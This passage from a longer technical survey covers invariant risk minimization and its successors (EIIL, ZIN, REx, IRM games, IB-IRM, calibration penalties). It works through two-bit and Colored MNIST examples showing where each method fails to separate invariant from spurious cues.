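Dividing the data by colour does more damage. Colour is an effect of the label here, and it is usually right when it conflicts with shape. A shape that indicates 1 therefore usually goes with a label of 1 in one part and a label of −1 in the other, so shape is no longer invariant. Colour passes the test because each colour occurs in only one part, the same reason a stamp naming the country passes. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing a dataset by arbitrary variables can produce diverse environments but can also introduce spurious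 correlations and destroy the invariance.

The new correlations can even link unrelated things. Suppose that 10% of people have an infection, 10% independently have a broken leg, and a hospital admits everyone with either. In the whole population, infection is equally common among people with and without a broken leg. Among admitted patients, everyone without a broken leg has the infection, but only 10% of those with a broken leg do. A researcher who used admission to define the environments would find a strong association that the division had created.

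### Hospitals, countries, writers and dates

Natural divisions follow how the data arose. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) compares environments to natural experiments, with a base environment as the control group and the others as treatment groups. As in an experiment, a division can only reveal the effects of things that differ between the groups, and it misleads if the outcome influenced which group each data point went into. The table gives hypothetical examples.

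| Division | What it could reveal | What it could miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Dependence on a scanner's settings or a ward's markings | A treatment tube that appears in ill patients' X-rays everywhere; referrals that send the sickest patients to one hospital |
| Country | Dependence on backgrounds such as grass | Habits that photographers share in all the countries |
| Writer | Dependence on slant or stroke thickness | Marks from a form or scanner that all the writers used |
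| Date | Dependence on seasons or old equipment | A change in how doctors define the disease, which makes a true cause look variable |

For text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats sources such as formal book reviews and informal tweets as environments with the same task but different vocabulary, style and local biases. This works only if the labels mean the same thing across sources, which they might not if book reviewers supply their own ratings while hired annotators rate other people's tweets.

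Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that even when a medical image comes with a device, hospital and department number, it remains unclear how best to turn these into environments.

### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager and colleagues propose a method, EIIL, for data with no environment labels at all. It exploits the tendency of ordinary training to pick up varying cues:

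1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and then keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 gradient penalty of the reference model as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environments, such as group DRO.

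On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mainly on colour. Creager and colleagues prove that if a model uses only the varying cue, here colour, the split that most violates invariance puts examples whose colour matches their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second. Because shape's errors are independent of colour's, shape is still wrong 25% of the time in both environments, so IRM keeps shape and discards colour.

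This contrast is much sharper than the original one between error rates of 10% and 20%. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy and IRM with the original environments reached 65.5%, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

Maximizing the violation does not always produce a useful division. Putting all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other violates the invariance condition just as much. The average label would be 1 in one environment and −1 in the other whatever the shape, so shape would fail the test too. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several divisions can reach the maximum.

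EIIL also depends on the reference model having learned the wrong cue. To test this, Creager and colleagues varied the proportion of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, colour was the better cue in training, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With less than 10% flipped, shape was the better cue, so ERM learned shape and did well. EIIL then inferred environments in which shape was unreliable, and failed. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every proportion of flipped labels.

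A reference model that uses a mixture of cues can still be good enough. Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match their habitat. EIIL with group DRO raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true groups reached 84.6%. Reference models with less training worked better, probably because networks learn easy cues such as background first. EIIL also helped on a dataset of online comments, but there the researchers tuned all the methods on validation data with group labels, so they still used some information about the groups.

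### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that pooled data alone cannot reveal which cues are invariant. Their example uses two possible worlds, each with two equally large environments:

- In World A, the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments. It matches the colour 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- In World B, the label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments. It matches the shape 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

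In the pooled data from either world, shape is right 75% of the time and colour 85%, and their errors are independent. Both cues are right in 63.75% of examples, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Without the environment labels, a learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer and will fail in World B if it chooses shape or in World A if it chooses colour. With the labels, IRM can identify the right cue in each world.

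Lin and colleagues extend this to other distributions by reversing the roles of the features. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s$ the varying ones. A second process can first generate $X_s$, then the label given $X_s$, and finally $X_v$ given both. By the chain rule of probability, the result has the same joint distribution:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y).$$

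In the second process, $X_s$ causes the label and $X_v$ is an effect. Choosing between the two processes requires more information or an assumption.

EIIL assumes that whatever the reference model has learned is the cue that varies between environments. To test this assumption, Lin and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST for World B, in which shape matches the label only 10% of the time in the test environment.

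| Method | Test accuracy in World A | Test accuracy in World B |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM and EIIL each did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both. EIIL's success on the original dataset therefore depended on colour being the wrong cue there.

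### Auxiliary variables

ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, makes use of additional information $Z$ about each example, such as the time or place at which someone recorded it. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, or partly to several. ZIN trains this function and the predictor against each other:

1. Train the predictor with ERM while adjusting $\rho$ to make the predictor's invariance penalty as large as possible.
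2. Fix the resulting environments and train the predictor to reduce its loss plus the penalty, as in IRM.

In the theoretical version, the penalty measures how much the loss would fall if each environment had its own classifier. The practical version uses the squared gradient instead. Unlike EIIL, ZIN cannot assign examples according to their individual labels, because $\rho$ depends only on $Z$.

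Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if $Z$ satisfies two conditions. Let $H(Y \mid A)$ be the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains once $A$ is known. The first condition protects the invariant features:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho.$$

No division based on $Z$ may help to predict the label once the invariant features are known. The second condition exposes the varying features. For each varying feature $X_s^k$, there must be some $\rho$ and a constant $C > 0$ for which

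$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C.$$

The proof also makes other assumptions, including that every feature adds some information about the label and that the learner can choose from a list of separate features. Lin and colleagues extend the result to linear mixtures of features but not to general neural networks.

Both conditions are also necessary. ZIN discards some invariant features if the first fails and keeps a varying one if the second fails. The label itself is not a valid $Z$, because it leaves no uncertainty about $Y$, which violates the first condition. The example's position in the dataset is not valid either, since a division based on it can separate the examples by label. This result also applies to EIIL, because it gives every example its own assignment.

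Lin and colleagues simulated what happens when each condition fails. They placed examples on a map and made the reliability of the varying cue depend on the first coordinate but not the second. The invariant cue predicted the label correctly 80% of the time. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% with the first coordinate as $Z$. It fell to 16.8% with the second coordinate, which violates the condition on varying features, and to 58.9% with the input and label together, which violates the condition on invariant features.

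With real data, researchers can't check the first condition directly, because it refers to the invariant features the method is supposed to find. They have to argue for it from prior knowledge. Lin and colleagues recommend variables that are related to the label only through the invariant features, or not at all, and rule out direct causes and effects of the label.

In one experiment, they classified land cover from satellite data, training on other continents and testing on Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, while ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate to its direct relation to land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% without auxiliary variables, so knowing the location helped little.

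In another experiment, models had to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was correlated with gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was about 47.6% for ERM and for ZIN with one annotation as $Z$, 67.3% for ZIN with seven annotations, and 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which a smile probably makes more visible. If so, that annotation is an effect of the label, and ZIN did well even though the annotations violated its conditions.

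### Assumptions in later methods

Later methods replace the missing environment labels with other assumptions. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments and training an invariant model, but derives the environments from an assumed graphical model of the data. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) train the penalty weight together with the model in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*. For data without environment labels, they reuse ZIN's division by auxiliary variables, so they still need a suitable $Z$.

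*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns whole trajectories to environments, even when the number of environments is unknown. A trajectory contains many observations of the same system, which may make trajectories easier to group than single photographs with one label each.

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe a circular problem in which identifying the varying cues requires good environments, but defining good environments requires knowing which cues vary. Lopez-Paz finds a related idea in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who considered isolating the relevant features of a problem equivalent to defining the transformations that leave it essentially the same.

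Matymov and colleagues create environments by transforming the data, for example by rotating images or changing their backgrounds, and learn which transformations to use during training. Their theory bounds the average loss on mixtures of environments close to the learned ones, but does not show that the method finds the invariant cue. The researcher still chooses the family of transformations, and this choice determines which cue is treated as invariant, a question the pooled data leave open. Recolouring digits while keeping their labels makes sense in World A, where colour does not cause the label, but would remove the right cue in World B.

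*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes two checks on constructed environments. The first is whether the input contains enough information to predict the environment, with a threshold of 0.05 nats (a unit of information). The second is whether any association between environment and label runs through the input. These checks can detect a useless division, such as a random one, but not a harmful one. Dividing Colored MNIST by colour passes both checks, because colour is part of the input, yet it makes the relationship between shape and label vary across environments.

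The same problem arises with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) aim to remove biases such as a preference for long or flattering answers. They show that the hidden variables behind people's intended preferences are identifiable in theory, even without a measured proxy for the biases. This is consistent with the impossibility result because they assume a process that generates the text from the hidden variables behind both the intended preferences and the biases. That process may not fit a particular dataset. If people choose longer answers because those answers are more complete, a reward model that ignored length could lose part of what people value.

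## Where the practical penalty fails, and the proposed repairs

IRMv1 penalizes a predictor only when rescaling all its predictions would lower the loss in some environment, so it does not penalize some predictors that rely on a cue whose relationship to the label varies between environments.

### Errors that cancel

Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in the two-bit environments, the simplified model of Colored MNIST. In the favourable case, where IRMv1 works, the invariant cue $X_1$ is wrong 25% of the time. In the unfavourable case it is wrong only 10% of the time, while the varying cue $X_2$ is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The invariant cue is now the more accurate one in both environments, which seems to make the problem easier. The table gives each method's solution with unlimited data, using half the squared error as the loss.

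| Method | Predictor | Loss when $X_2$ is wrong 20% of the time | 25% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.692X_1 + 0.246X_2$ | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | $0.8X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Single-number version | $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but this is their predictor's loss at an error rate of 80%. At 90% the loss is 0.30. The single-number version relies on the varying cue more than ERM does, and with either figure it does worse than ERM when that cue reverses.

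The damage is limited to the model's confidence. All three trained predictors follow $X_1$ when the cues disagree, so they are right 90% of the time in every environment. But when $X_1$ is 1 and $X_2$ is −1, the single-number version predicts only 0.294, while the average label for that combination in the new environment is 0.976. This error would mislead a doctor who used the output to decide whether to order another test, but it would not affect someone who needed only the predicted class.

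The predictor passes the test because its errors cancel. When both cues are 1, it predicts 0.956, slightly more than the average labels of 0.946 and 0.929 in the two training environments. When only $X_1$ is 1, its prediction of 0.294 is well below the averages of 0.385 and 0.5. Scaling the predictions up would reduce the loss in the second case and increase it in the first. In each environment the two effects balance exactly, so no rescaling reduces the loss.

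### More environments and a larger penalty

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, sent Kamath and colleagues a short derivation that shows when this happens. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate of $X_1$, and let $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$, where $\beta_e$ is the error rate of $X_2$ in environment $e$. A predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ passes the gradient test if

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

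Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another leaves $2a w_1 w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the two invariant predictors, $aX_1$ and zero. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, which means $X_1$ is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. The favourable case has an error rate of 25%, so it does not have the problem. With logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues find the same failure at error rates below about 7.7%.

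Since $b_e$ does not appear in the solutions, they pass the test whatever the error rate of $X_2$. Adding environments of the same kind therefore cannot rule them out and can only change which one has the lowest training loss. The solution with a positive $w_2$ has the lowest loss as long as the average error rate of $X_2$ across the training environments is below about 29%. Adding an environment with an error rate of 90% would raise the average to 45%, and the single-number version would then return $0.8X_1$. But ERM on the same data would give $X_2$ a weight of only 0.04, leaving the penalty little to correct.

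Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the solution worse, because it puts more weight on $X_2$. At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is the same as ERM and gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.246. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution moves smoothly towards that of the single-number version, where the weight is 0.331. The ERM predictor's gradients are already close to zero, at about 0.0013 and −0.0013, and the nearest solution that removes them is the wrong one. It raises the total training loss from 0.311 to 0.318, whereas $0.8X_1$ would raise it to 0.36.

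### The failure in neural networks

Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on Colored MNIST with these error rates, using 100 random settings for each method. With the original fully connected architecture, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM. When they selected the network that did best on each method's training objective, both selected networks did about as badly as always predicting zero. IRMv1 had therefore lost the advantage it showed in the favourable case. In theory, IRMv1 should do worse than ERM here, but it did not in these experiments.

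One reason may be that this architecture has to separate digit from colour before it can weigh them. Kamath and colleagues also built a network with separate branches for the grayscale digit and the colour, which is closer to the two-bit model. The failure was more apparent there, especially when they swapped the roles so that colour was the invariant cue. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss, the usual choice for classification. The experiments confirm that the gap between IRM and IRMv1 can affect trained networks, but they do not show that it is the main problem in practice.

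### Faults of the exact version

Solving the exact IRM problem would close this gap but leave two other faults. The first is how IRM chooses among invariant predictors. In the earlier example of two cues that resemble medical tests, one of which is inconclusive more often in some places, each cue alone gives an invariant predictor. IRM picks the one with the lower training loss, even if it is nearly useless elsewhere.

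A stricter form of invariance does not necessarily help. In that example, the full distribution of the label given either test is already the same in every environment, but how often each result occurs changes. Requiring the joint distribution of label and features to be the same would select the reliable test, because the loss would then have to be the same too. But no representation can meet that requirement if the label's frequency differs between environments. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the environments that could occur.

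The second fault appears with finite samples. Sampling error leaves no useful predictor exactly invariant, as in the earlier test with slightly altered error rates. If the labels remain perfectly balanced, only the zero predictor is exactly invariant. In a real sample, the label frequencies also differ slightly across environments, so even a constant predictor fails.

Kamath and colleagues suggest a tolerance, accepting a classifier if its loss in each environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible loss on the same representation. If sampling error makes $X_1$ wrong 24.5% of the time in one environment and 25.5% in another, the loss of $0.5X_1$ exceeds the best loss by 0.00005. If the error rates of $X_2$ are 10.5% and 19.5%, the loss of the best shared classifier on $X_2$ exceeds it by about 0.004, some 80 times as much. A tolerance of 0.001 would therefore accept the classifier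 on $X_1$ and reject the one on $X_2$. But checking this condition requires finding the best classifier for every environment, which is the nested optimization that IRMv1 was meant to avoid. Kamath and colleagues leave a practical method as an open problem.

### Equal losses

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace the gradient test with a comparison of losses. If a model's loss differs between two training environments, a more extreme change in the same direction could increase it further. Their method, risk extrapolation (REx), therefore tries to make the training losses both low and similar. One version, MM-REx, extends worst-case training to weighted sums of the losses in which some weights are negative:

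$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \ \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$$

With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ this objective is group DRO, and with a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ it extrapolates beyond the training environments. In the favourable two-bit case, the ERM predictor has a loss of 0.167 when colour is wrong 10% of the time and 0.269 when it is wrong 20% of the time. Weights of −1 and 2 give $2 \times 0.269 - 0.167 = 0.371$, which is exactly its loss when colour is wrong 30% of the time. Weights of −7 and 8 give its loss at 90%, so the objective can match the loss in the test environment without using any data from it.

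The version that Krueger and colleagues found simpler and more stable, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e R^e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a penalty weight, not an error rate. In the two-bit environments this closes the gap left by IRMv1. The loss of $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + w_1^2 + w_2^2 - 2aw_1\big) - b_e w_2(1 - aw_1).$$

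Only the last term depends on the environment, so equal losses require it to be zero. The sum of the other terms is lowest at $w_1 = a$ and $w_2 = 0$, which also makes the last term zero. Exact REx therefore selects the correct predictor, $aX_1$, at any error rate of $X_1$, including $0.8X_1$ in the unfavourable case.

Krueger and colleagues prove a more general result for linear structural equation models. Suppose the environments include three interventions on each input, which fix it at three different constants. A predictor with the same squared loss in every environment must then have the true causal coefficients. The proof works because the loss of any other predictor is a quadratic function of the constant. In the worked example with the exposure $X_1$, the illness $Y$ and the symptom $X_2$, fixing the symptom at $c$ adds $b^2c^2$ to the loss of a predictor that gives it a weight of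 $b$. The increase is the same for $c = 1$ and $c = -1$, so two interventions may not rule out the predictor, but a third at $c = 2$ does. Ten inputs would require 30 such interventions.

The theorem assumes that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs and that the label is equally noisy for every input. REx fails badly when the noise in $Y$ changes between environments, as it does in the original worked example. There, the squared error of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

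$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2.$$

For the losses to be equal at $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the bracket must be zero, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Exact REx then predicts the illness from the symptom alone, which gives a loss of 1 in both environments. It doesn't use the exposure alone because that gives losses of 10 and 20. IRM gets this example right. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and report that REx performed poorly on synthetic regressions with changing noise.

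REx has an advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. IRM does not improve on ERM in this case, but equalizing the losses, as REx does, can still make a model use more of its capacity on inputs that are rare in one environment. Krueger and colleagues tested this on three variants of Colored MNIST, in which the training environments also differed in class balance, digit mix or shades of colour. V-REx did better than IRMv1 on all three, but neither method was dependable. In a random search over 340 settings at a strong level of imbalance, REx beat chance in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three variants, and IRMv1 never did.

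Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* that V-REx's penalty lacked a theoretical justification. They change the penalty slightly and derive a way to tune its weight. They claim to recover an invariant predictor only "under certain conditions".

### A game between environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) addresses the nested optimization by giving each environment its own classifier on a shared representation and using the average of these classifiers to make predictions. Each classifier is trained to reduce the loss in its environment while the others stay fixed. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no environment's loss can be reduced by changing its classifier alone.

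If the classifiers are unrestricted, any environment can turn the average into any function by changing its own classifier. At an equilibrium, the average must therefore be optimal in every environment, which is the exact IRM constraint. The cancelling errors that pass the single-number test would not remain at an equilibrium, because some environment could use a nonlinear classifier to correct the two groups separately.

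An equilibrium may not exist, however. If the representation contains only the symptom from the worked example, the best total weight is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second. Each environment can undo the other's changes, so their contributions grow without limit in opposite directions. Limiting each contribution to between −1 and 1 stops this, but the second environment then contributes 1 and the first −0.048, for a total of 0.952, so the symptom stays in the predictor. For a single cue, such limits produce a weight of zero only if the best weights in the training environments have opposite signs. A cue such as grass, which is more common behind cows in one environment than in the other but never indicates a camel, would keep the smaller of its two weights.

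### Discarding surplus information

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that for many classification tasks the problem is the invariance principle itself. They call invariant cues fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those cues are known, and partly informative if a varying cue does add information. In the original Colored MNIST, the shape is partly informative because the colour reflects the final label, including its random flips. In most photographs of animals labelled by people, the animal's shape is fully informative.

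For the fully informative case, they use an example with two bits. The label equals the invariant bit $x_{\text{inv}}$, and the varying bit $x_{\text{spu}}$ is a copy of it with errors. A linear classifier that gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the varying bit a weight of 0.5, and answers 1 when the total exceeds 0.75, makes no mistakes. No other classifier can do better in any training environment, so this one is invariant by definition, and even infinitely many environments of this kind would not exclude it. Suppose the varying cue is the greenness of the background, and a new country has grass with a value of 2, greener than any in the training data. An animal with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0$ then scores 1, which exceeds the threshold, so the classifier wrongly answers 1.

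Ahuja and colleagues prove several results about such tasks for linear models:

- If the training values of the invariant cues fall into two separated groups, and the cues can take new values later, no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error. Many boundaries fit between the groups, and the data do not show which is right.
- If every combination of cues that can occur also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with predictors that use varying cues.
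- If the invariant cues keep to their training values but the varying cues do not, ERM and IRM both fail.

Their repair for the last situation comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what predicts the label and compress everything else. They measure compression by entropy. If the varying bit matches the invariant one 90% of the time, a representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits. The invariant bit alone has an entropy of 1 bit and predicts equally well, so choosing the one with lower entropy removes the varying bit.

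Compression alone fails when a varying cue is both compact and more accurate than the invariant ones. Ahuja and colleagues therefore look for the predictor with the lowest entropy among invariant predictors whose average loss is below a threshold. In the fully informative case, they prove that this works for linear models if the varying cues in training are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. The result holds for any new values of the varying cues. In the partly informative case, their guarantee covers regression and requires more than $2d$ sufficiently diverse environments for $d$ inputs.

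The practical version, IB-IRM, adds the variance of the output to IRMv1, because for a given variance the entropy cannot exceed that of a normal distribution:

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big]$$

Dropping the gradient penalty gives IB-ERM. The table shows the methods' accuracy on images in new environments. In the second version of Colored MNIST, selection bias links the colour to the label, and the shape is fully informative about the label. Ahuja and colleagues put the two photographic datasets in the same category, assuming that the people who labelled them did not rely on the background.

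| Dataset | Invariant cues | ERM | IB-ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | Partly informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, selection bias | Fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | Fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO (objects on backgrounds) | Fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

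On both photographic datasets, the best method had no invariance penalty. IB-IRM is also sensitive to its settings. On a synthetic version of the cow and camel task, its error rate was zero with three training environments but 43% with six, while IB-ERM's was 2%.

Ahuja and colleagues accept that criticisms of the IRMv1 penalty apply to IB-IRM too. The unfavourable two-bit case shows why the added term does not help there. For any predictor with a mean of zero that passes the single-number test, half the squared error equals $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{Var}(\Phi))$. If $\lambda$ is large enough to enforce the test, each environment contributes

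$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \big(\gamma - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\mathrm{Var}(\Phi).$$

No value of $\gamma$ makes $0.8X_1$ the single best predictor. When $\gamma$ is below 1/2, predictors with a higher average variance are better, so the one that uses $X_2$ (0.68) beats $0.8X_1$ (0.64). When $\gamma$ is above 1/2, always predicting zero is better than either.

### Calibration in every environment

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes training models to be calibrated in every environment separately. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the prediction are related to illness differently in the two hospitals.

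For a binary label, calibration in every environment is almost the same as exact invariance. Such a classifier satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = p] = p$ in each environment, so the average label for a given output is the same in all of them. Conversely, if the average label for each output is the same in every environment, replacing the output with that average gives a calibrated classifier with no greater squared error.

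Wald and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for each environment, which they call Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE). For an environment with $m$ examples, it is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - p_i)(c_j - p_j)\,k(p_i, p_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer to example $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The function $k$ is larger for more similar confidences. This makes it much harder for overconfidence in one group to cancel underconfidence in another, which is how the wrong predictor passes IRMv1. In the unfavourable two-bit case, that predictor is right 69% or 75% of the time when it is 65% confident, so the penalty rejects it. Only $0.8X_1$ and the constant predictor remain, and the training loss favours $0.8X_1$.

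The penalty also has a smaller loophole, because it groups examples by confidence and ignores which class the model chose. Suppose a model is 80% confident whichever class it predicts, but is right 90% of the time when it predicts one class and 70% of the time when it predicts the other. If it predicts both equally often, the errors cancel.

Wald and colleagues prove that, when cues are normally distributed, a linear classifier calibrated in more than $2d$ sufficiently diverse environments must give zero weight to all $d$ varying cues. With one varying cue, the theorem needs at least three environments. Two are not always enough, since the earlier predictor $1.618z_c + z_e$ gives the correct log-odds in two environments and is therefore calibrated in both. They regard their theory as motivation more than justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

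For regression, their definition of calibration includes the predicted variance, which brings back a limitation of invariant causal prediction. In the worked example, the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so no model based on $X_1$ alone is calibrated in both.

On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, fine-tuning an ERM network with CLOvE raised its accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. Part of this gain probably has nothing to do with varying cues. Adjusting the finished network's outputs with a single increasing function raised accuracy to 71.2%, and such an adjustment can only move the threshold between the classes, not change how the network ranks two images.

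Calibration may also help choose settings when there is no test environment to tune on. Across 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST, the average calibration error on held-out training data had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Since a constant predictor can be well calibrated, Wald and colleagues recommend choosing the best-calibrated network among those above a minimum validation accuracy. This minimum must be chosen carefully, because in Colored MNIST anything above 75% would exclude every network that uses only shape.

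### Combined objectives and modified penalties

IRMv1 and REx fail in different places, which suggests using both. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* adds the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 and treats the training loss and the two penalties as separate objectives. It looks for a Pareto optimal solution, one that no other solution improves on in one respect without doing worse in another. In the unfavourable two-bit case, the objectives have these values:

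| Predictor | Total training loss | Passes the gradient test? | Difference between the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.311 | Almost | 0.011 |
| $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$ | 0.318 | Yes | 0.017 |
| $0.8X_1$ | 0.36 | Yes | 0 |
| Always zero | 1 | Yes | 0 |

Among the predictors that satisfy both conditions, $0.8X_1$ has the lowest loss. Combining the conditions works less well in the worked example, where the noise in $Y$ changes between environments. Only $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and the zero predictor pass the gradient test, and each has twice the loss in the second environment as in the first. The only linear predictor with equal losses is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which fails the gradient test. Low loss, a zero gradient and equal losses then conflict, and someone has to decide which matters most, a choice that multi-objective training makes explicit but does not settle.

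*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) addresses networks large enough to memorize their training data. If a network fits every label almost perfectly, its loss and the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty are close to zero in every environment, so it looks invariant whatever cues it uses. The Bayesian version replaces the single classifier with a posterior distribution, which assigns each possible classifier a probability given the data. It penalizes the difference between how well the shared posterior and an environment's own posterior explain that environment's data. Using posteriors preserves some of the uncertainty that memorization hides. With more data, each posterior narrows towards a single classifier, so the method mainly helps with finite samples and does not make up for missing environments.

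The total-variation method that Wang, Lai and Zhong proposed in 2025 treats the IRMv1 penalty as a measure of how much the loss varies with the classifier. It replaces the gradient's square with its absolute size, an idea from image restoration, where absolute penalties preserve sharp edges. If the penalty depends only on the single-number gradient, neither this change nor the learned penalty weight can remove the wrong two-bit predictor, because the gradient at that predictor is exactly zero in every environment. Increasing the penalty weight moved IRMv1 towards this wrong solution.

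*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) attributes the weakness of many IRM penalties to limited diversity among the environments and oversized networks. It proposes adding synthetic distribution shifts to the penalty, which could expose a cue whose relation to the label hardly varies in the training data. In the two-bit case, however, changing the error rate of $X_2$ does not help, because the wrong predictor passes the test at every error rate.

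### Failures that the repairs inherit

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can fail when there are too few environments or when a flexible predictor changes its rule outside the training data. The proposed repairs can fail in the same two ways, at least without further assumptions.

For the first, we return to the example with one invariant cue $z_c$ and two varying cues, whose means are $(1, 0)$ in one environment and $(0, 1)$ in the other. The score $z_c + z_{e,1} + z_{e,2}$ equals the true log-odds in both environments, so the predictor is calibrated and its gradient is zero in both. Its losses are equal because the score has the same distribution within each class. It also has the lowest pooled loss of any linear predictor, so it is best on all three objectives of the Pareto version. Changing the shared classifier would not lower the loss in either environment, so the predictor is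 an equilibrium of the game and leaves no gap for the Bayesian version to penalize once data are plentiful. A small bottleneck penalty would shrink the weights without removing the varying cues. Yet the predictor fails when the means of the varying cues become $(-1, 0)$.

The second failure involves a predictor that uses only invariant cues near the training data and the ERM rule everywhere else. If a fraction $p$ of the training examples falls outside the first region, the predictor's losses differ between environments by an amount of order $p$, so the V-REx penalty is of order $p^2$. Its calibration and the variance of its output also change only through those few examples. With many varying cues, $p$ is far too small for any of these penalties to detect in a realistic sample. As with IRMv1, this shows that such a predictor exists but does not show that training would find it.

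The guarantees for the repairs avoid this construction by restricting the predictors or the environments. The theorems for the information bottleneck and for calibration concern linear models, whose rule cannot change outside the training data. Krueger and colleagues have a theorem for nonlinear models, which states that a predictor must use the true causal mechanism of $Y$ if its losses are equal under every possible intervention on the inputs. Because it requires every possible intervention, the theorem does not apply to a finite set of training environments.

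## What experiments with neural networks show

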